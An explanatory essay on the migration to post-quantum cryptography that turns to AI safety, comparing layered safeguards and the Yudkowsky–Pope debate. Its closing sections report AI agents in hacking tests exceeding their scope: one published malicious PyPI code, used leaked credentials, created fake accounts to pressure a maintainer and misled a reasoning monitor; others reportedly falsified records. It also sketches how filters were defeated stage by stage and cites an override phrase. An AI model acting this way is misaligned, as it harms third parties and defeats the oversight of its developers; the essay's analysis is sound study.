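An attack on a recorded TLS connection would target the public-key exchange that set up its AES key:

1. The eavesdropper records the handshake and the encrypted data, and stores both.
2. Years later, a large quantum computer or a new mathematical method makes it possible to compute the shared secret from the numbers that the two sides sent in the open.
3. The eavesdropper derives the AES key from that secret and decrypts the data.

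The eavesdropper never has to attack AES, which quantum computers would weaken much less than RSA or Diffie-Hellman.

The attacks on TLS mostly yielded login cookies and passwords, which a website can cancel, unlike a diagnosis or the name of an informant. In August 2023 the NSA warned that later decryption could be devastating for information that must stay secret for a long time.

US officials have since become more definite that this is happening. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order in June 2026 warned that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data. In December the NSA (2026) stated that adversaries are already collecting it, though it gave no examples. The claim is plausible because collection requires only access to a cable and a lot of storage. But nobody can store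 everything that crosses the internet, so eavesdroppers presumably choose their targets.

### Why signatures are easier to save

A forger has to fool someone who is checking the signature at the time. If everyone stops accepting RSA signatures before anyone can break RSA, a forged one is useless. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates just in time.

Once a signature scheme breaks, a forger could produce a contract dated ten years earlier, so genuine signatures from that time would no longer prove anything. Owners of old documents can prevent this by having them signed again under a new scheme before the break.

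Devices are harder to protect because many contain a chip that checks the signature on their basic software, or firmware, before running it, using a method that may be impossible to change after sale. Anyone who could forge those signatures could install whatever firmware they liked. The NSA therefore wants buyers to insist on quantum-resistant firmware signatures from the start, since the only fix later may be to replace the hardware.

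### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the timing problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the move to new cryptography will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old cryptography. There is trouble if

x + y > z

Suppose x is 10, y is 5 and z is 7. The last data under the old scheme is sent in year 5 and must stay secret until year 15. An attacker can read it from year 7, so it is exposed for 8 years. Data sent today is exposed for 3 years, from year 7 to year 10.

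Finishing the migration in one year instead of five would cut the longest exposure from eight years to four. To avoid any exposure, this organisation would have had to finish three years ago, because x alone is three years longer than z. Even an instant switch now would leave data from the past three years exposed for a time.

A new discovery that brought the break forward to year 4 would be even worse, because attackers could read messages as people sent them during the last year of the migration.

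Nobody knows z, the time until the encryption can be broken. IBM's 2023 Condor processor has 1,121 qubits, far fewer than the roughly one million that Gidney estimates would be needed to break RSA. But that estimate had fallen twentyfold in six years, so an organisation that planned around the older figure would have set z too high, even with no change in the hardware. An attack that needs no quantum computer could reduce z further.

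### Forward secrecy, hybrids and agility

TLS 1.3 already has one defence against recording, called forward secrecy. When older connections used RSA to encrypt the shared secret, anyone who recorded them and later stole the server's private key could decrypt them all. TLS 1.3 normally uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange in which both sides pick new private numbers for each connection and then delete them, so a stolen server key doesn't help decrypt old recordings.

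Forward secrecy protects against stolen keys but not against a mathematical break. An attacker who can compute the secret from the recorded public numbers doesn't need the deleted private ones. Forward secrecy still forces the attacker to break each connection separately, and if a break occupied a quantum computer for a day, one machine could read only 365 connections a year. But attackers can sometimes share the work between connections, as in the Logjam attack, where one precomputation for a prime could be reused against the many servers that used it.

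A hybrid key exchange stays secure if one of its two methods is broken. The browser and server run an elliptic-curve exchange, a form of Diffie-Hellman with short keys, and a second exchange using the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. They hash the two secrets together to get the key, so an attacker who learns only one secret can't compute the key. The middle-sized version of ML-KEM adds about 2.3 kilobytes to the handshake.

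In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid key exchange that combined SIKE, a post-quantum scheme, with elliptic-curve cryptography. When researchers broke SIKE on an ordinary computer three years later, the elliptic-curve part still protected the test traffic from attackers without a quantum computer.

The elliptic-curve half gives no protection against an attacker who has a quantum computer, however, so a recording made today is only as safe as ML-KEM. The lattice papers of November 2026 slightly reduced confidence in ML-KEM. CIRG, the group that reviewed them, wants NIST to prioritise standardising more public-key schemes of diverse designs, even less efficient ones. One candidate is HQC, which NIST selected in 2025 and which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

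Cryptographic agility means building a system so that its owner can replace an algorithm without rebuilding the rest of the system. The NSA asks for systems to have spare processing power and memory because nobody knows how large the next algorithm's keys will be. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says agility is needed because cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to.

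Agility has its own risks. The choice of methods in TLS made attacks like Logjam possible, so system owners have to remove old methods as well as add new ones. In Mosca's terms, agility reduces y, the time migration takes, but it doesn't protect data that has already been recorded.

### How far the migration has got

Browsers have moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic on its network used post-quantum key exchange, and the share has probably grown since. This figure covers only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare. The connection between Cloudflare and the website may still use an older method.

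Web certificates have been slower to change, partly because post-quantum signatures are large. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Thanks to harvesting, this is the right order in which to do things. The official US deadlines follow it too:

| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | All new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
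| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The federal dates come from the description of the June executive order in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports instead that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) gives the start of 2031 as the shared goal of the American and British authorities.

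Even the earliest of these dates is late for some secrets. If an agency uses the old cryptography to send a file at the end of 2029, and the file has to stay secret for 25 years, any break before the end of 2054 exposes it.

The work is also slow, and some of it has to happen in order. An organisation can't issue new certificates until it has set up the authorities that will sign them. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) reports that by September only 16 implementations of post-quantum cryptography had the certification that federal buyers need, so those buyers have few products to choose from.

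### The disclosures of December 2026

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA advised the operators of US national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its new reason, in addition to quantum computers, was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use.

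In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly supported a faster transition. Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, said that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

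The agencies did not name the cryptography, and many people connected the warning with the lattice papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier, as Otto's article did. Matishak and Martin noticed that this didn't fit with the NSA's reference to companies in the plural, or with its guidance, which still directed people to the lattice standards. In the guidance, the NSA also told operators to remove several methods that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use, without saying that anyone had weakened them. National security systems were not supposed to be using these methods anyway. For systems that couldn't switch yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of established schemes, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

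The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned other algorithms, which are in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had heard about it from its US partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change over quickly.

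On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were the source. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected.

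They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. Both had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

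The recommended remedy is to switch to the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key encryption and signatures but leave AES in place, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key schemes. The NSA would be unlikely to suggest 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap if it knew of a practical attack on it. However, this advice is weak evidence about the weaknesses, because the people who wrote it were also trying to keep them secret.

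If the weaknesses allow decryption, withholding them protects recorded data only until someone else finds them. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. Organisations that migrate in the meantime will protect their future messages, but anyone who has recorded earlier ones can keep them and decrypt them once the weaknesses are known.

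### Goldwasser on disclosure

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define security for encryption in the 1980s, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the joint statement. She calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess it and respond. But she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research itself, since adversaries can make the same discoveries and nobody can count on keeping mathematics inside one country or a few AI companies. She also thinks AI can help cryptographers learn what it takes to break a scheme, and therefore how large its keys should be.

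Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her to defend their own testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI then withheld the attack, which is harder to reconcile with her reasons for trusting cryptography, largely open inquiry and independent review. Outside cryptographers can't review an attack they haven't seen, so they have to take the companies' word that the new standards don't share the weakness. People who find flaws in ordinary software often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish. That would be far too short here, given how long migration takes, but the companies have set no date.

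The secrecy does limited practical harm because, as the R Street Institute observes, organisations have to take the same steps however urgent the undisclosed discoveries are. But it does keep them from knowing which systems to fix first, which matters if they can't fix them all in the next year.

### Failures that developers can't undo

Some failures of AI systems resemble a forged signature, which is harmless once everyone has stopped accepting it. Others resemble recorded data. Many have a part of each:

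| Failure | What the developer can still fix | What the developer can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | Withdraw the update | Decisions that users made on its advice |
| A user gets past the safeguards and obtains dangerous instructions | Retrain the model or add a filter | The user still has the instructions |
| A thief copies the weights | Secure the next model | The thief still has this one |
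| A system copies itself onto outside computers | Shut down the copies that people can find | The copies that nobody finds, and whatever they do |

Stolen model weights are the closest match to harvested data. The thief can keep them and wait for better ways to remove the model's safeguards or get more out of it. But newer public models will eventually overtake the stolen one, so the weights have something like a secrecy time x, the period for which they must stay secret, which may be only a few years.

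The recorded data could include the weights of an AI model. A company encrypts weights when it sends them between data centres, but an eavesdropper could record the transfer and decrypt it later. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which an intelligence agency could easily store. The faster migration at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore protects their models as well as their customers.

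The danger from a system that escapes control, by contrast, might not fade, because the system could become more capable or get more resources while it was free.

### What an early-migration rule would ask

Cryptographers try to replace a scheme after it has been broken in theory but before anyone can break it in practice. A similar rule for AI would require developers to have a better safeguard working before models could defeat the current one, at least where a failure would be irreversible. Developers would have to start early enough to build the new safeguard, let outsiders attack it, and install it.

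METR's figures give a rough idea of how early that is. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years. Developers who need two years to replace a safeguard would then have to start when models can manage tasks only about one-eleventh as long as those that would let them defeat it. If the doubling time were four months, the fraction would be one sixty-fourth. Nobody knows which tasks would let models defeat the safeguard, so this calculation can't produce a date, but it does mean that developers who wait for a clear failure in ordinary use will probably be too late.

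The rule would require something like the NSA's inventory. A developer would list the safeguards that each model depends on and what would defeat each one. It would also decide in advance what evidence should trigger a replacement. Misbehaviour in an artificial test would count as evidence, just as an attack on a cipher counts even when it is impractical to carry out. If no replacement were ready, the developer would have to withhold the model or keep it out of settings where a single failure could not be undone.

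That last requirement could delay AI developers indefinitely. Eight large companies could endorse a faster move to post-quantum cryptography because the new standards already existed, but developers have nothing comparable to adopt for hidden goals.

The rule is much easier to follow when protecting model weights from theft. Developers can give fewer people access and limit how fast data leaves the system, as Anthropic said it had begun to do in 2025. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which gives the developer a reasonable chance of noticing the theft.

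The R Street Institute warns that agencies should start the post-quantum transition immediately but not rush to finish it, because installing new algorithms on systems that can't handle them would cause outages. Similarly, a developer who hurriedly replaced a well-tested safeguard with a new one could make a model less safe.

### Do layers fail together?

Cryptographers address that problem with hybrids, which add a new scheme while keeping the old one. AI companies also combine safeguards. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its actions, and restrict what it can access, so a harmful action has to get past every layer.

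How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attempt in ten. If the misses are independent, only 1 percent of attempts get past both. But if half of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, that cause lets 5 percent of attempts past both, and the total is about 5.3 percent. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 5.0 percent.

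A hybrid key exchange combines two methods based on mathematical problems with no known connection, so breaking one doesn't help an attacker break the other. AI safeguards are often much more similar to each other. A filter may be a language model trained on much the same text as the model it guards, so the same trick can work on both. A model that can tell when people are watching might mislead both the testers and the monitor.

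Attackers can also defeat the layers one at a time. In *STACK* (2025), researchers at FAR AI and elsewhere tested a set of filters that had stopped every conventional attack on a collection of dangerous requests. They then found a way past each stage separately and combined these methods, and 71 percent of their attempts succeeded.

CIRG advises combining different kinds of mathematics, and it similarly makes sense to combine AI safeguards that work in different ways. The outside process that shut down most of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 didn't rely on the agents' good intentions, so it could work after those had failed.

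Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, monitors or access limits. The only remaining protection is the model's own training, which the thief can usually undo for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

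## Deciding how far alignment resembles cipher design

If training is all that protects a stolen model, it matters whether anything will search for the flaws that training left. People who take cryptography as a guide to alignment assume that a hostile user or the model itself will. Their critics think developers can train a very capable model without creating anything like a codebreaker.

### The argument from optimisation

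Yudkowsky's argument requires only an optimiser strong enough to find high-scoring options that its designers missed, whether or not it is hostile. His colleagues at MIRI add that loopholes combine. A program may have a dozen flaws that are each harmless in ordinary use, and still fail when an attacker chains several together. Testing each of the twelve flaws alone would miss all 4,083 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order.

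Coral, the security professional in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, argues that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something. Developers who run one anyway, and block every harmful route they can think of, are betting that the search won't find one they missed. Coral would rather restrict the system to methods an operator has approved. She also distrusts combining many weak defences. In her example, an amateur applies twenty homemade ciphers in a row, expecting at least one to hold, but an NSA intern could break them all in an afternoon.

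Extra parts can even do harm. On Arbital, the site that first hosted *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky cites the German Enigma machine. In 1926 its designers added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels for a second scrambling. As a side effect, no letter could be encrypted as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain 20-letter phrase could slide the phrase along the encrypted text and discard every position where any letter matched, on average about 54 percent of them. Yudkowsky expects complicated safety schemes to fail for similar reasons.

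The argument is convincing for strong optimisers, but it does not settle whether trained models are strong optimisers. Unlike AIXI, a language model has no formula that makes it rank actions by reward, and nobody knows how closely its behaviour resembles a search for the highest score.

### A security tester's lessons

elspood's *Security Mindset* (2022) makes a similar case from experience. The pseudonymous author had attacked and defended software for a living since 2000. One client hired elspood every year to test its website, and every year the site had the same flaw, which let an attacker type program code into a form and have other visitors' browsers run it. The client's developers had only blocked the attack text from the previous report. The real fix was to encode whatever users typed, so that browsers would display it and not run it.

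OpenAI had a similar experience with "Ignore all previous instructions". But elspood recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because programmers found the right fix for this flaw only after seeing many wrong fixes. Alignment researchers may not get many examples of the failures that matter most.

elspood later looked for ways to make whole classes of flaws impossible, and found them for about 80 percent of the flaws in web applications. Usually this meant taking something away. Programmers stopped writing buffer overflows, in which a message spills into memory meant for something else, once their tools no longer let them manage memory directly. This lesson carries over well to the tools that AI agents use, since a developer can simply not give an agent the ability to send money. It carries over badly to a model's goals, because nobody knows which part to take away.

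The essay concludes that people should expect total annihilation by default from an unaligned superintelligence, since programmers can't secure even simple software after decades of practice. Most software is insecure, as elspood says, but that evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. The flaws in TLS were survivable, and we can't infer from experience with websites whether AI failures would be.

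### Pope's objection

In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who then put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, argued that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from computer security to apply. Developers can double a model's size or its training data, and it usually works as well as before or better. Cryptographic designs don't tolerate changes like that. Leaving a single mask off the last block made OCB2 forgeable. Others who share Pope's view add that flipping one bit in an ordinary program can crash it, while deleting random parameters from a language model hardly affects it.

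One reader replied that this concerns a model's abilities, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about its aims. A rocket with twice the thrust in every manoeuvre is more powerful, but it won't reach the Moon. A model that tolerates random changes may also fail when an adversary chooses the changes. Carlini showed this by altering an image of a cat so that a classifier labelled it guacamole.

Pope's other argument is harder to answer. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the attacks it misses. But a training method that produces a well-behaved AI 99 percent of the time will keep doing so, because nothing in the mathematics of gradient descent adapts to defeat it. Pope calls such a method very close to a full solution.

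How close this is to a solution depends on what the 99 percent measures. Pope clearly means that each model trained with the method has a 99 percent chance of turning out well. If a company trains 20 models this way, there is an 82 percent chance that all of them turn out well, which is good but uncomfortable if one bad model could be a catastrophe. If the figure meant that one model behaves well in 99 percent of its actions, the method would be nowhere near a solution. Over a task of 1,881 actions, the length of one test run in 2026, that model would behave badly about 19 times.

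He accepts that users attack models, but points out that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. He also thinks that perfect resistance to attack is too strict a standard for good values. Enough pain or hunger could make any human act badly, but we still trust people, partly because they try to avoid such situations. An AI that avoided inputs likely to corrupt it might be trustworthy for the same reason. He adds that raising a child with a security mindset would be terrible parenting.

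### Where the two sides still differ

One critic told Pope that he had overlooked the obvious source of intelligence, the AI itself. Safety methods that work on a system that can't reason about them may stop working on one that can. Pope replied that a misaligned AI would be an opponent and that security thinking would then be appropriate, but he wants researchers to concentrate on not creating such an opponent in the first place. The critic agreed that the training process is not itself an adversary.

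The remaining disagreement is narrower than either side's rhetoric suggests. Developers choose training data and a rule for scoring a model's outputs. The critic thinks few of these choices produce an aligned model, so developers need a security mindset to pick one, while Pope thinks many do. His evidence is that models have become much better at inferring what people want from limited instructions, mostly because developers start from models that have already learned from huge amounts of text. For instance, as its initial training went on, a language model called RoBERTa came to prefer grammatical rules over superficial shortcuts, even when the examples it was later trained on fitted both.

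Others argue that a program has to be exactly right, but that there may be many ways to be a decent mind, just as there are many kinds of decent people. A secure cipher is a very narrow target, because nearly all possible ciphers are weak. If alignment is a broad target, a small error in training gives a slightly worse model, but if it is a narrow one, the same error could give a model that works against its developers. Nobody has measured how broad the target is, and RoBERTa's grammar is only weak evidence about the aims of a much more capable system.

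Some of the disagreement is also about what "security mindset" means. Schneier, whose first example was an ant farm, meant a habit of asking how things can fail. Critics often treat it as a theory of how software behaves, and object that neural networks behave differently. But someone can still ask how a network might fail, even if it tolerates deleted parameters. This answers the objection, but a habit of looking for failures doesn't tell anyone how common they are. Dropping assumptions also takes time, and another researcher in these debates pointed out that it might not be worth the delay.

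### Asking for a working attack

Security researchers guard against imaginary dangers with the rule that anyone who claims a flaw should produce a proof of concept or get out. lc's *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023) recommends this rule for alignment. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so critics gain by listing everything that might go wrong, while hardly anyone gets credit for noticing that a system such as online banking works nearly all the time.

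lc, another pseudonymous author, also argues that people who only talk about attacks tend to get them wrong. In an invented dialogue, somebody who has heard of buffer overflows warns a programmer in the 1980s. Both assume that an overlong message would overwrite the program's own code, so the programmer makes the code read-only, and the real attack still works. In a second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The critic spends eight weeks building one and discovers that the message overwrites an address, which makes the program jump into the attacker's text and run it. They now know to forbid running anything stored in that part of memory. lc admits that attackers would eventually get around this too, by reusing code already in the program, but the defenders would at least be starting from a correct picture.

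There is some evidence that alignment researchers pay more attention to alarming results than to results that undercut them. One fear is that training might produce a second optimiser inside a model, with aims of its own. According to one sceptic, a simple experiment produced something like this, but the effect disappeared in a more realistic experiment that far fewer people heard about.

A later reviewer of lc's post observed that nobody should want a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested that people without a demonstration should admit that they are unsure. Cryptographers also accept attacks that nobody will ever run, such as the biclique attack on AES, because an exact definition of what counts as an attack lets them check it on paper. Alignment researchers can't settle arguments that way, so they need demonstrations more than cryptographers do.

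### Guarantees, steps and Dai's doubt

Some AI safety researchers accept the comparison with security but draw a less alarming lesson from it. They say that security engineers make systems safer step by step rather than seeking airtight guarantees, and that even RSA depends on nobody having found a fast way to factor large numbers. A reader objected that cryptographers made much of their progress by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. The researchers agreed, but replied that a proof about encryption doesn't settle where to keep the private key, and that theory has so far been less useful for neural networks.

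Researchers can improve a method step by step only if they can tell whether each step helped. Wei Dai, who warned against homemade metaethics, doubts that alignment researchers will be able to. In most of computer science, people can define a concept, prove theorems about it, and run a program to see whether it works. Dai expects all of this to be many times harder in alignment, so that researchers might never have much confidence even in a method that works.

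Dai points out that cryptographers took decades to refine their definition of security. In the strict modern version of the guessing game, the attacker can have any other encrypted message decrypted before guessing. Bleichenbacher's attack on TLS succeeded with much less help than that, so the allowance is more reasonable than it sounds. According to Dai, the earliest deployed public-key schemes were all broken. If alignment goes the same way but more slowly, developers may have only approximate methods when they need exact ones, and the approximate methods could do harm by making people feel safe enough to hurry.

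If nobody can define alignment well enough to test it, nobody can check whether a system meets a worst-case standard either, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's side as well as Pope's. The problem is smaller for Pope if he is right that the target is broad, because a roughly right method would then be good enough.

### What Anthropic's models did

When Pope and his critics argued in 2023, they had little direct evidence on whether capable models would act like opponents, but there is more now. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

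The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that one of the target's users regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It took more than 1,300 actions to get a PyPI account, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and then published malicious code under the package's name. PyPI removed the code within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms checking new software. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's database.

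Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic said that no model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and it largely accepted the model's explanation. It changed its mind after rerunning the model from chosen points in the record, with altered evidence:

- Separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own and judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1 percent.
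- As the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real internet made it say that the target might be real in 88 percent of reruns, up from 11. It went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way.
- A line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original upload plan every time, although in 22 percent of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it.
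- A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier.

If the model had been honestly mistaken, its behavior should have changed with the evidence. Intent to do harm also fits poorly, because a model with that aim would have had little reason to stop when told that the target was real. Anthropic attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue and carried on despite the risk. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to evade oversight.

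The company was judging its own product, although it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. One result is also hard to explain by carelessness alone: Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when told they were private, and in 13 percent otherwise.

The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model was much less likely to continue when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

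A separate incident in July looks worse. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

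*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that replayed the situation. The model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. So a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

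Whether Mythos 5 was an adversary depends on whose adversary we mean. It was certainly an adversary to the maintainer, since it lied to get past someone who was protecting a project. Nobody found that it was working against Anthropic. OpenAI's agents came closer to opposing their own developer when they coordinated their July break-in and in some cases falsified records.

Both sides can use these results. Pope can note that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents this severe, although most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to cause one. In a simulated copy of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, so training can evidently shape this behaviour. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs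 unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's model carried out such attacks more often than its two predecessors.

Yudkowsky can point out that a model with no apparent wish to hurt anyone found a route that nobody had meant to leave open, just by trying hard to finish its task. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the PyPI case because the model's talk of a simulation misled it as well. The monitor would have failed in the same way if the model had been lying. However, cruder defences would have worked. The filters on Anthropic's public model would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and a properly disconnected network would have prevented all four.

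### The comparison point by point

A cipher has one kind of adversary, but an AI developer may have to deal with hostile users as well as with the model, and the two differ on nearly every point:

| | Cipher | Model that users attack | Model that might oppose its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the adversary sits | Outside, without the key | Outside, sending prompts | Inside the system |
| Whether defenders can shape it | No | Hardly | Yes, by training it |
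| Whether a secret helps them | Enormously | A little | A little, but they can also inspect and rerun the model |
| Average or worst case | Worst | Worst | Disputed |
| Whether they can bound its effort | Yes, for known attacks | Partly, by limiting queries | Partly, by limiting time and access |

The comparison with cryptography therefore fits hostile users much better than it fits the model. Like codebreakers, these users adapt, share what works and need only one success. The main difference, as with image classifiers, is that the developer has nothing like a key.

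The biggest difference from cryptography is that developers can shape the model, whereas no cryptographer can train eavesdroppers to be honest. This favours Pope's view, although training that punishes visible misbehaviour may teach a model to hide it. Developers can also stop a model partway through a run, change what it has seen, and rerun it as often as they like, which codebreakers' victims could never do with their adversaries. Anthropic did this at action 67 and found that its first explanation was wrong. Reruns are less useful if the model can tell them from the real thing.

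Developers need to worry about the worst case only if something searches for it, as with the one-kilobyte program in Yudkowsky's dialogue. In the PyPI case, the model searched hard for a way to complete its task, not for a way to do harm.

An adversary's effort is the hardest point to compare. Cryptographers can say how many operations the best known attack on AES-128 takes, and that nobody can perform that many. A developer can limit how long a model runs, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. But no one knows how to calculate what a more capable model could do in 34 hours.
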